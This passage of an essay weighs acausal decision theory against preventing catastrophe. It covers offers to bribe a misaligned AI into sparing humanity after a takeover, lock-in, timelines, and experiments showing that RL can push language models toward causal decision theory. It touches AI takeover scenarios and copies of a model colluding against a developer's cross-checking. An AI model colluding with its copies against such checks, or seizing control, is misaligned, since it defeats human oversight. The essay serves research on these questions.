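- Our minds and circumstances differ more from those of AIs than from those of evolved aliens, so the correlation may be too weak to matter.
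- Even if it isn't, Finnveden doubts that ECL would tell us to give random AIs more than half the weight we give ourselves.
- The argument applies mainly to AIs that have universe-wide values and practise ECL, and a misaligned AI may do neither.

ECL could also reduce the priority of preventing other kinds of extinction, which is the main alternative for people who want to protect the long-term future. The two reductions partly cancel when a funder compares the two kinds of work.

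An AI that practised ECL might also treat us better. It might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone, if this benefited distant agents whose cooperation it wanted. Finnveden points out that some of those agents would have to care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours, more than about anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. Aliens who want more happiness in the universe, for example, might prefer that the AI use our solar system to create happiness.

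### Could we pay an AI to spare us?

David Matolcsi (2024) proposes a more direct arrangement in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humanity succeeds at alignment and settles much of the reachable universe. Our descendants could then run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated society, they would give it ten planets in the real universe for leaving the humans alone, provided it permanently commits to doing so before it can work out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise, it would get at most a computer to run on.

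An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Sparing us costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare us when

10p > 1 − p,

or when p is above about 9 percent. One commenter objected that nothing we promise today can bind our descendants. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that they will pay, the threshold rises to about 17 percent, but our descendants could offer more planets to make up for it.

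Despite the title, Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick. It amounts to acausal trade, in which people in worlds where alignment succeeds give up resources so that people in worlds where it fails survive. A total utilitarian would refuse to give up ten planets for one. Matolcsi would make the trade out of a more ordinary wish that friends and their children not be killed, and expects that enough other people would too.

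Nate Soares, who had earlier argued that decision theory won't save us from a misaligned AI, replied that the simulations add nothing to the argument. He thought the trade depends on whether the survivors have enough to offer. If humanity succeeds in a fraction q of the relevant branches of reality, the survivors must offer more than (1 − q)/q planets for each planet spared. With q at one in a million, that is about a million planets, a small part of the reachable universe. But Soares suspected that q could be below 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², in which case everything the survivors owned would hardly be enough to save a single star.

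A q this small is compatible with some optimism about alignment. You might give humanity a 20 percent chance of success because you don't know how hard alignment is. If it is too hard for us, we may fail in almost every branch that starts from today, and those are the branches where we would need rescuing.

Matolcsi and another commenter answered that small accidents change the odds of disaster by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Quantum events can affect who is born, for example, and a single researcher's career might lower the risk by one in ten billion. Soares largely accepted this for branches that separated from ours decades ago, but not for those that separated in the last few years. The older branches contain more survivors, but those survivors have less connection to us and many more doomed populations to rescue. They would also have to outbid everyone else who wants something from the AI.

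Matolcsi then proposed a bet to be settled by a panel of judges. While the two were working out the terms, Soares conceded one of his main objections, that survivors couldn't identify which civilisations to save among all those that might have existed. Survivors could wait until real aliens nearby were about to release a misaligned AI, and make the offer then. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in that situation would have a reason to accept.

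Soares still thought that this amounted to selling us to aliens, and that whatever they did with us would more likely be strange than pleasant. He conceded that a non-negligible share of them might be acting on an agreement that benefits us rather than on a whim. Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations as well, in case the AI eventually found no friendly aliens within its reach.

The plan could also fail in ways that don't depend on this dispute. The AI might have goals that our descendants would refuse to support, or might not take the idea of a simulation seriously. Leaving Earth habitable might also delay its expansion, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could make it lose up to one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe, far more than ten planets. Our descendants could still compensate it for that loss. Preventing killing during the takeover itself would be harder,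 because an AI in a race for control might gain more from using weapons of mass destruction than it would lose in reward.

How much this should reassure us depends on what we want to protect. An even chance that the AI would honour the arrangement would halve the expected number of people killed after a takeover. But the AI would keep the rest of the reachable universe, so almost everything at stake in Bostrom's argument would still be lost. Matolcsi accepts this and wants people to keep trying to prevent a takeover in the usual way.

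## Why might preventing catastrophe come first?

Someone can believe that nearly all the value we could attain is acausal and still want to spend the next few decades preventing disasters on Earth. If humanity has to survive before it can do much about distant agents, and the questions about those agents can wait, it makes sense to work on survival first. Several arguments support this order, and each has a weak point.

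### Resources for whatever turns out to matter

One of these arguments builds on Christiano's point that our descendants could trade resources in this universe for influence elsewhere, or spend them exploring other ways to gain that influence. Christiano therefore thought that even someone with 50 percent credence in a theory that gives overwhelming weight to infinite universes should probably secure this universe's resources first. A misaligned AI would take the reachable galaxies both from someone who wants to fill them with happy lives and from someone who wants to trade them away, so for now both should do the same work.

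Survivors could also study these questions while taking far fewer resources from everything else. Another participant in the discussion expected few people to mind if a superintelligence used the energy of one spare star for philosophical calculations, but expected them to object if it then wanted 99.99 percent of the energy in every reachable galaxy for something that looked like senseless waste. Today only a few people can do conceptual research on AI, and moving even one of them noticeably reduces the effort available for other work.

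This argument applies better to trade and Dai's richer universes than to ECL, which people can practise with whatever resources they already have. It also doesn't show that whoever ends up with the galaxies will use them well. If humanity survived but never thought about distant agents, it would own all the resources and gain little of the acausal value.

### Who is best placed to answer?

Deferral means leaving a question to later people or AI systems who will be better placed to answer it. Finnveden thinks our successors will be better placed because they will know much more about which other value systems exist, and because they will be deciding what to do with the universe, which is where the answers matter most. Finnveden would therefore leave them most questions about what humanity should eventually do, except a few where an early mistake might be irreversible. We can still try to make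 our successors a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, but Finnveden notes that we already had reason to do that.

Another reason to wait is that we can't test claims about our correlation with aliens. Researchers may build on a mistaken claim without noticing, and more capable successors would then have to recheck all of that work. But our successors won't be able to test such claims either, so waiting helps only if they become better at reasoning without tests.

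The simplest argument is that catastrophe can be irreversible. People can postpone questions about acausal value and return to them later, but only if they survive. This favours preventing catastrophe first, as long as those questions stay open. A government or an AI system could close them by making a binding commitment before anyone has thought the matter through.

### Security before reflection

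In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposed a strategy for humanity that follows a similar order. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes its three phases: reach existential security, hold a "Long Reflection", and then achieve our potential. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of the Long Reflection as a period when we would "have room to breathe". Humanity would use this period to work out which kind of future is best before committing to one.

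Security has to last, because even a small risk adds up over time. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would survive for another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be slightly over 90 percent. Extremely low risks needn't keep falling, because a steady risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

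Ord guessed that reflecting for centuries or longer would be worthwhile, but did not think humanity would need a complete answer before moving on. It would need enough confidence in its general aim before each irreversible step. Humanity would lose little by waiting. In the discussion of Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord puts the upper limit on reflection at millions of years, after which we would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future.

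Ord allows that some ethical questions may be even more urgent than existential security, and that people should look for these and study them alongside the work on security. Whether any acausal question is that urgent depends on what we would lose by waiting to study it.

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep the future open for so long. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, many small local choices often add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress might damage our rationality and capacity for moral progress, which would undermine the reflection itself.

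Ord answers that neither he nor William MacAskill, who also developed the idea, proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This is far less demanding than what Hanson criticises, but it would still be hard to enforce because AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence.

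### A model with two chances

A small model shows what these arguments depend on. Let p be the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, and q the chance that the survivors then handle acausal questions well. Let V be the ordinary value of our future, and A the acausal value that good handling would add. The expected total is

p(V + qA).

Raising the probability of survival, p, by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (V + qA) to the expected value, because survival brings the ordinary value V and a chance q of the acausal value A. Raising q by one point adds 0.01 × pA, because good handling makes a difference only if someone survives to do it. If V is 1, A is 100, p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, a one-point increase adds 0.61 for p and 0.70 for q.

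The next table keeps the same chances and changes only A:

| Acausal value (A) | One point of p | One point of q | Value of q relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 60.01 | 70 | 1.17 |

A huge acausal value therefore doesn't by itself favour acausal research. Raising A from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the comparison, because we get that value only if we both survive and handle the questions well. However large A becomes, a point of q is worth at most p/q times as much as a point of p, which here is 1.17 times.

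When A is very large, raising the lower of the two chances by a point adds more value, just as lengthening the shorter side of a rectangle by a centimetre adds more area than lengthening the longer side. In 2020, Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. If p, our chance of survival, is five in six and q is still 0.6, a point of q is worth 0.83 and a point of p is worth 0.61. If our chance of survival is only 0.4, a point of p is worth more, because a point of q is then worth 0.40.

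How easily each chance can be changed usually matters more than these differences. If a grant could raise p by 0.02 points or q by 0.005 points, spending it on p would be about three and a half times as good as spending it on q. If so few people work on q that the same grant could raise it by 0.05 points, spending it on q would be almost three times as good as spending it on p. Nobody has measured how much a grant would raise either one.

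The model assumes that a catastrophe destroys all the acausal value, but a misaligned AI might still cooperate with distant civilisations. If we could expect 20 percent of A after a catastrophe, a point of p would be worth 0.41 instead of 0.61.

It also assumes that survivors who handle acausal questions badly only miss a benefit. Suppose that handling them badly instead does as much harm as handling them well does good, so that failure subtracts 100. A point of q would then be worth 1.40 and a point of p only 0.21. If q were below about 0.5, survival would do more harm than good on average. Anyone who defers these questions is therefore relying on our successors to avoid great damage, as well as hoping they find the right answers.

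### What changes if q can wait?

In the model so far, we can raise p and q only once. The case for preventing catastrophe first depends on being able to raise q later. Suppose we can do one project now, and survivors can do another later. A safety project would raise p by a point but has to happen now. An acausal project would raise q by a point whether it happens now or later.

| Plan | Final chances (p, q) | Expected total |
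|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.70, 0.60 | 42.7 |
| Acausal project now; safety project too late | 0.70, 0.61 | 43.4 |
| Safety project now; acausal project after survival | 0.71, 0.61 | 44.0 |

Starting with the safety project is better, even though a point of q is worth more than a point of p, because we then get both improvements. This holds as long as there is more than about a 13 percent chance that the survivors will do the acausal project.

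That threshold depends on q, and the case for deferral is weakest when q is low. If q is 0.1, a point of p is worth just 0.11, and the chance that survivors will do the acausal project must exceed about 83 percent. But such a low q means that we expect survivors to handle these questions badly, so it is hard to believe they will also do the research we left for them.

### Will the survivors reflect well?

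Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. They care a great deal about status, and flattery or plausible arguments can easily mislead them. Giving them more time, or AI systems that help them think, might not be enough. Dai wants humanity to preserve the conditions in which it has made slow moral progress, and not to build superintelligence until it has corrected its flaws.

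Dai partly reverses Ord's order of security before reflection. In Dai's view, we can secure our future only after most of the correction is finished, because even a civilisation protected from every other risk could reason its way to a terrible conclusion or stop reflecting too soon out of overconfidence. Ord replied that his order is still "roughly right", since we should deal with current dangers before settling down to think. He said it was a simplification to suppose that we could remove every trap first, but he expected most traps to appear slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

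Ord is optimistic because people made a lot of moral progress over the last three thousand years, without any formal structure and often in very difficult circumstances. But nobody during that time could make a mistake permanent for the whole species. Empires fell, and later generations rejected their doctrines. If AI lets a government or company preserve its views indefinitely, this record is much weaker evidence of what to expect.

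Even a free and peaceful civilisation might not converge on good answers. One commenter on Dai's post warned that slightly different versions of the same reflection process could end in violent disagreement, because everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next. If so, our successors may be able to reopen a question but be no better at answering it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, considers the argument that very rich people will satisfy their personal wants and spend almost everything else on doing good. If so, even a weak interest in distant agents could eventually direct many resources towards them. But the paper points out that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and that people can also spend their surplus on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator who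 feared changing their mind could choose never to hear the relevant moral arguments.

AI could help people reflect much faster, though perhaps not with every part of reflection. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) recalls that MacAskill suggested in 2018 that reflection could take 10,000 years, while some people now take seriously the possibility that it will last only weeks or months. Torges distinguishes learning facts, which AI can speed up enormously, from changing what we value, which takes human time. Acausal questions involve both, so AI systems might quickly improve our estimates of what other civilisations are like, but people could still need generations to decide how much they care about those civilisations.

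### Is survival enough?

*Beyond Existential Risk* attacks a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If P is the chance of avoiding one and K is the expected value of the future when we do, an action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ improves the future by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from improving what survivors do. In the model above, P equals p and K equals V + qA, so acausal research contributes to the second part. Maxipok leaves out that part unless bad outcomes are severe enough to count as existential catastrophes.

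The paper gives an example in which preventing extinction loses more expected value than it saves. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government could remove the risk, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 percent through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity. Expected value would be 99 percent of its potential without the government and 95 percent with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

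A similar loss could affect acausal value. Suppose a treaty raises p from 0.70 to 0.71 but lowers q from 0.60 to 0.59, because it gives control of advanced AI to a group less willing to examine its own views. The total falls from 42.7 to 42.6, so on these numbers the treaty does slight harm, although it looks good to anyone who counts only the reduction in risk.

For someone who accepts an A of 100, surviving but handling acausal questions badly achieves only 1 unit of a possible 101. Under the original chances, humanity has a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, a 28 percent chance of surviving but handling these questions badly, and a 42 percent chance of success. Since an existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, that person could reasonably count the second outcome as an existential catastrophe too. "Prevent catastrophe first" would then include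 making sure that survivors handle acausal questions well.

*Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that different groups will divide up the future's resources, so some groups might handle distant value well while others ignore it. The model still works if q is the share of resources controlled by groups that handle it well. Increasing that share could then depend as much on who gets power over AI and space as on whether anyone has solved the theory.

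Those decisions may come soon and have lasting effects. Lock-in happens when an early choice or accident permanently fixes later values or ways of reasoning, and the paper considers it at least as likely this century as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of themselves and checking that their goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of space permanent. Even a short dictatorship could lead to lock-in if it used ten years in power to gain twenty more, and then had AI that could keep it there.

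This weakens the case for thinking only about survival, but doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for acausal research. The paper suggests delaying irreversible decisions, putting expiry and reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. These measures would leave room to improve q later without requiring anyone to know what distant agents want.

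### How long do we have?

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately and substantially slowed down. At that point, roughly speaking, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

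Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep greatly improving one another without more computing power or new data from the outside world.

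The faster forecast also changed quickly, so plans should allow for more than one date. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the project now estimates has already happened.

A two-year project that starts now has about an 80 percent chance of finishing before such an explosion if Erdil is right, and less than a 50 percent chance if Kokotajlo is. These odds apply to both safety and acausal projects, so short timelines favour work in either area that produces results quickly. They favour safety work in particular because it may be too late to raise p once powerful AI arrives, when it may still be possible to raise q.

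If advanced AI arrives early, it could also study acausal questions for us sooner. A trusted system might do a philosopher's year of work in a day, so starting that work ourselves now would gain us only a few years. Those years would hardly matter if the reflection lasted for centuries.

Acausal questions can wait until we have an AI system with a good record on problems that we can check. Alignment is harder to defer, because if we ask AI to solve it, we have to rely on the AI before we know whether we can trust it. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano still hopes that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence, and he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within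 a year.

An AI with good intentions could still be bad at philosophy and persuade its users of a mistaken argument about distant agents. If developers train early systems to agree with their users about such arguments, and those systems help to train their successors, the mistake could last. Short timelines would then leave little time to raise either p or q. If the first powerful systems stay open to correction, a few years' head start on acausal research is worth much less, unless someone has to make an irreversible decision during those years.

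## Which acausal questions might be too late to answer afterwards?

Finnveden and other proponents of ECL would leave most acausal questions to our successors, except for a few that events in the next several years could settle badly and permanently. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives three ways this could happen. We might build a misaligned AI. The people in charge of an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or we might give an AI the right values but leave it prone to serious errors when it first thinks about ECL, because nothing in its training was similar enough.

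The argument for early work is strongest if a civilisation's views on decision theory depend on where it starts. If our successors would reach the same conclusions about ECL whatever we did this decade, early work would mostly save them time.

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen have based a research programme on the case for urgency. In their proposal on the funding site Manifund, they argue that an aligned civilisation could lose all its resources by mishandling acausal interactions, or multiply the value it creates by handling them well. They want people and AI systems to think carefully about decision theory before a naive view becomes fixed. They call it plausible that AI systems will lean towards causal decision theory (CDT) for bad reasons at a time when it matters, but give no probability.

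### Why CDT would build more CDT

Suppose an AI that follows CDT is designing its successor, which will face Newcomb's problem twice. One predictor will read the successor's code tomorrow, while the other made its prediction yesterday by studying the designer.

The successor's code will causally affect tomorrow's prediction, so the designer wants the successor to take one box in that case. If the prediction was made yesterday, it is already fixed, and the designer wants the successor to take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. The resulting policy, called son-of-CDT, cooperates with whatever the new code can affect and ignores every other correlation.

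Code written on Earth can never affect distant agents, just as it can't affect a prediction made yesterday. The successor will therefore ignore its correlation with those agents, and it will have the same reason to pass this policy on. Becoming more intelligent needn't change this, because a system could understand EDT perfectly and still conclude, by its own standards, that switching to it would be a loss.

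An EDT agent would preserve its own theory for a similar reason. The proposal acknowledges this and aims for a future in which people choose a theory only after a lot of careful reasoning. It focuses on CDT, which it treats as the most worrying theory.

A decision theory could also spread through people. Most people know little about the subject, and asking a chatbot is much easier than finding an expert. If early AI systems lean towards CDT, their users could pick up the same habits of thought without ever discussing decision theory, and then approve of the next systems because they share those habits.

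These mechanisms are clearest for an agent that applies one fixed decision theory to everything, including the design of its successors. Today's language models are less consistent. Their training data includes arguments on both sides, and they can switch between them within a single answer. So the first question is whether training could push them firmly towards CDT.

### How training could instil CDT by accident

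In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. A version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can favour CDT. Let p be the probability that the model takes one box, and suppose the predictor knows p. The reward is 10p, minus 1 if the model takes one box on that attempt.

All the attempts in a batch come from the same model, so 10p is the same for each, and those that take both boxes always score 1 point more than those that take one. Training therefore makes two-boxing more common, and p falls. A model that always takes one box earns 9, and a model that never does earns 0, so training steadily lowers the model's reward. The algorithm compares actions while holding the prediction fixed, as a causal decision theorist does.

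Bell and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it as showing that agents that learn how valuable each action is can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best once you assume you will follow it. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because someone sure of doing so expects that box to be full and would then do better by taking both.

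A model trained this way might not endorse CDT in a philosophical discussion. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) tested this on Moonshot's language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a copy of the model. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1.

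For each version, the model made 16 attempts at a time, and each attempt's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about its attitudes, 24 answers moved from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and two moved the other way. In 18 of 20 attempts, it agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, which it had never done before training.

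However, the new attitude was fairly shallow. LessWrong is an online forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

The researchers designed the experiment so they could observe the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Commercial training could involve far more interaction between models, but with a weaker and noisier push towards CDT. Further training might also easily reverse the effect.

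Commenters on the experiment disagreed about whether companies would fix the problem unprompted. One said that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their AI systems coordinate, and can do so by giving all the copies on a team the same reward, so that no copy gains by undermining the rest. Another replied that companies would be satisfied with son-of-CDT, which can coordinate in commercial settings, and would have no commercial reason to care about ECL. But training that rewards cooperation between copies would probably also make models more sympathetic to EDT or FDT, since these are the main theories the models know of that recommend such cooperation.

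Some commenters thought a drift towards CDT could make AI safer. For example, a developer might use one copy of a model to check another copy's work, and the check is little use if the copies cooperate with each other against the developer. CDT could therefore make an AI takeover easier to prevent but later cooperation with distant agents less likely. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen think developers could get both the safety and the cooperation by training only certain systems to follow CDT, but they don't expect developers to take that much care by default.

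### What language models think of CDT so far

In December 2024, the team published a benchmark of decision-theoretic reasoning, now called DTBench, partly to detect this kind of drift. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Its 407 multiple-choice capability questions test whether a model can reason about situations where someone predicts its behaviour or where it deals with near-copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper independently checked them all. Another 130 questions, the ones used in the Kimi experiment, ask about attitudes. One states that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, and asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

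The team found that models that score higher on the capability questions tend to favour EDT over CDT. This pattern has continued in newer models. According to the title of a post Nguyen co-wrote in August 2026, capability and a dislike of CDT are almost the same thing for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each chose FDT all 100 times.

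These results weaken the case for urgency. The proposal predicted that AI systems would stay relatively bad at decision theory compared with skills such as persuasion, but by August 2026 Fable 5 was answering 98 percent of DTBench's capability questions correctly. A developer of the benchmark interpreted the trend away from CDT as a sign that companies had not yet done much of the training that would favour CDT. They could do more of it as they train larger teams of AI agents.

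Models may also act differently from how they answer. A model could praise FDT because its training text favours it, and still defect against its copies. DTBench can't rule this out because it only tests answers to questions. If 100 identical answers in favour of FDT came about by accident, they are a reason to worry about lock-in. Someone who thinks the question is still open should be uneasy about AI systems all giving the same answer, whichever one it is.

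### What would we lose?

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an idea of what would be lost if AI systems settled on CDT for good. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill theirs with a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values their own private project 1,000 times as much as one galaxy of the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's private projects.

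| What the owners do | Value to you |
|---|---|
| Everyone funds private projects | 1,000 |
| Everyone funds the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| Everyone else funds the shared good and you don't | 1,000,999 |
| Only you fund the shared good | 1 |

Everyone would do 1,000 times better if they all funded the shared good. But whatever the others do, you gain 999 by keeping your galaxy for yourself, so people who follow CDT and can't make a binding agreement will all fund private projects. Someone who follows EDT should fund the shared good if doing so is evidence that each of the others is at least 0.1 percentage points more likely to do the same.

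People who follow CDT could still get most of this gain by voting for a tax. Forethought considers this the most reliable method, because voluntary contracts tend to fail. One refusal ruins a contract that requires every signature, and if it requires only 90 percent, people will be tempted to let others sign. Some might even change their values to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

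A tax can't help if one ruler owns everything. In another of Forethought's examples, people value private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. Ten billion people who divide $100 trillion equally and coordinate would spend $99 trillion on the shared good, while a single owner would spend nothing on it. ECL could persuade the owner to contribute, since it offers partners to cooperate with in other parts of the universe. Locking in CDT would therefore do the most damage if power on Earth was also highly concentrated.

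How much ECL would add depends on the number of correlated agents who share your taste for the shared good, divided by the number who share your private tastes. Forethought's researchers disagree about how large this ratio is, for much the same reason that Buhler and Finnveden disagree about influence and values.

The gain also depends on people's preferences continuing to respond to such large opportunities. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and they would not give more even if each dollar did a thousand times as much good. And the shared good could turn out to be worthless or harmful. For example, people might agree to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, or to punish wrongdoers excessively.

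### Committing too soon or learning too much

A rash commitment could do damage immediately, whereas a poor decision theory could do it slowly. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 10 units of resources. If A irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 8, and B finds out before making its own commitment, B's best response is to take 2. If both have made this commitment, they can't agree and neither gets anything.

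In a commitment race, whoever commits first has the advantage, so each side is tempted to commit before thinking the matter through. The two sides don't need to communicate. An AI that expected to deal with a distant civilisation could bind itself before working out what the other side was likely to do, hoping the other side would predict this and give way.

Finnveden gives commitment races as one way humanity could make an irreversible mistake in the near term. ECL might discourage such commitments, because an agent that seizes an advantage gets evidence that similar agents are doing the same. Careful research could therefore reduce the risk. But people and AI systems have to know about commitment races to enter one, and Finnveden notes that careless thinking about these topics could make the problem worse.

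An AI can also permanently lose its influence over distant civilisations' decisions by learning exactly what they decided, just as the postal worker's forecast removes a player's influence in Hofstadter's game. Likewise, if distant superintelligences already know everything we do, our actions are fixed from their point of view, and helping us gives them no new evidence that we will help them.

An updateless agent avoids the problem by acting on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. This is one argument for committing to ECL early, while we still know little. But according to Finnveden, no formalised decision theory completely protects an agent from being harmed by information.

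This danger seems more remote than a commitment race, which needs only a system that can bind itself and is foolish enough to do so. We would learn little about what any other civilisation has decided from a better estimate of how common civilisations are, and nobody is close to simulating one. The danger could become serious once an AI can model other civilisations in detail, but by then the AI may also be able to recognise it.

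The proposed remedies conflict. Finnveden suggests that it may be best to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. Nguyen suggests telling AI systems early that some actions could weaken their correlation with other agents, so they can avoid those actions until they have considered ECL. She acknowledges that correlation may not work this way, in which case there is no hurry, or that the loss might be negligible.

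Both dangers are better reasons for restraint than for a large research effort. A developer could decide, without first solving decision theory, not to let its systems make irrevocable commitments to distant agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen might also develop a policy for how AI systems should handle requests about potentially harmful acausal topics. That would take far less work than finding out what ECL recommends.

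### Shaping an AI that nobody controls

The exception with the clearest deadline is trying to make a misaligned AI considerate towards distant civilisations. This has to happen before the AI takes over, because no one will be able to change its goals afterwards. If the attempt works, the takeover would still lead to some good, because the AI would trade with civilisations that partly share our values instead of harming them.

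One idea is to give AI systems "porous" values, which leave room for bargains with others. For example, an AI's goals could have diminishing returns. Suppose it controls 100 galaxies and its utility is the square root of the number it keeps for itself. Giving up 19 would lower its utility from 10 to 9, a loss of 10 percent. If its utility were proportional to the number it keeps, the loss would be 19 percent. Diminishing returns therefore let the AI be more generous in return for benefits elsewhere.

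The team also suggests surrogate goals. An AI would come to care about something harmless, such as a worthless token, so that anyone who wanted to threaten it would threaten the token instead. Carrying out the threat would then destroy the token rather than harm the people or things the AI was built to protect.

Both ideas require developers to have some influence over the values of an AI they have failed to align. This could be possible, because one broad disposition may be easier to instill than a complete set of human values. But Nguyen treats it as an open question, and no experiment has shown that such a disposition would survive in a system capable of taking over. The square-root AI's goals would also give it a reason to take something from nearly every part of the universe it could reach, so it might be no less dangerous to us.

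Even if developers could shape a misaligned AI, they might not know which changes to make. Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell which would do more good than harm. For example, making an AI more willing to bargain could also make it easier to threaten.

Proponents have an unusual reason to try despite the poor odds. According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a sincere attempt makes us one of the civilisations that try to cooperate, and is evidence that others are trying too. Some of them will succeed, and everyone in the group benefits from their success. However, the same reason applies to any acausal project that benefits many value systems, so it doesn't make this one more urgent than the rest.

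### Agreements made in ignorance

Some agreements appeal only to people who don't yet know which side they will be on. Suppose two civilisations with different values are each trying to align their AI, and exactly one will succeed, with even odds. Success is worth 100 units to the winner and failure is worth nothing. If the winner gives up 5 units, it can produce 20 for the loser's values.

Before the outcome is known, each civilisation expects 50 units without an agreement and 57.5 with one, so both should want it. Once a civilisation has won, keeping the agreement means giving up 5 units for no apparent benefit. It may therefore have to commit now if it is going to keep the agreement later.

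Nguyen thinks it plausible that we should cooperate in this way with other civilisations that haven't yet built superintelligence. She is unsure whether people need to commit before they know how alignment turned out. A civilisation that succeeded at alignment might see that cooperating was the right policy all along and do so even without an earlier commitment, as an updateless agent would.

In a large world, the winner may not need to be updateless. It learns little from its own success about the many other civilisations that share its values, some of which will have failed. If its decision to give up resources is evidence that other winners do the same, its values are still better served elsewhere. Agents who care only about their own part of the universe lose the most by waiting, and they have little to gain from ECL anyway.

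The bargain in Dai's moral parliament, which trades influence in small universes for influence in vast ones, is of the same kind. When Dai asked about acting on this idea before its value was lost, Christiano replied that waiting probably does lose some value, but not much. He felt strongly that people should honour the trades they would have made in ignorance, and saw no need to stay ignorant to do so. He expected most people to agree, and thought acausal trade could recover most of whatever was lost.

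Christiano also thought the immediate stakes were small. In a small universe, altruists might have reason under the bargain to spend more on themselves. He was dividing his resources about equally between himself and others, and guessed that keeping everything would improve his own life by only 10 to 20 percent.

Humans may not be able to make the required commitments anyway. A commenter on the list of objections gave the example of resolving today to help many value systems, then later making a large sacrifice for them. Your later choice is evidence about other people facing the same sacrifice, but it may not be evidence about whether people in your present position made the resolution. The commenter was also wary of irreversibly changing one's values over an argument with so many disputed steps. An ideal agent could promise to change back if the argument turned out to be confused, but people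 can't reliably do that.

### Should we solve decision theory or build better philosophers?

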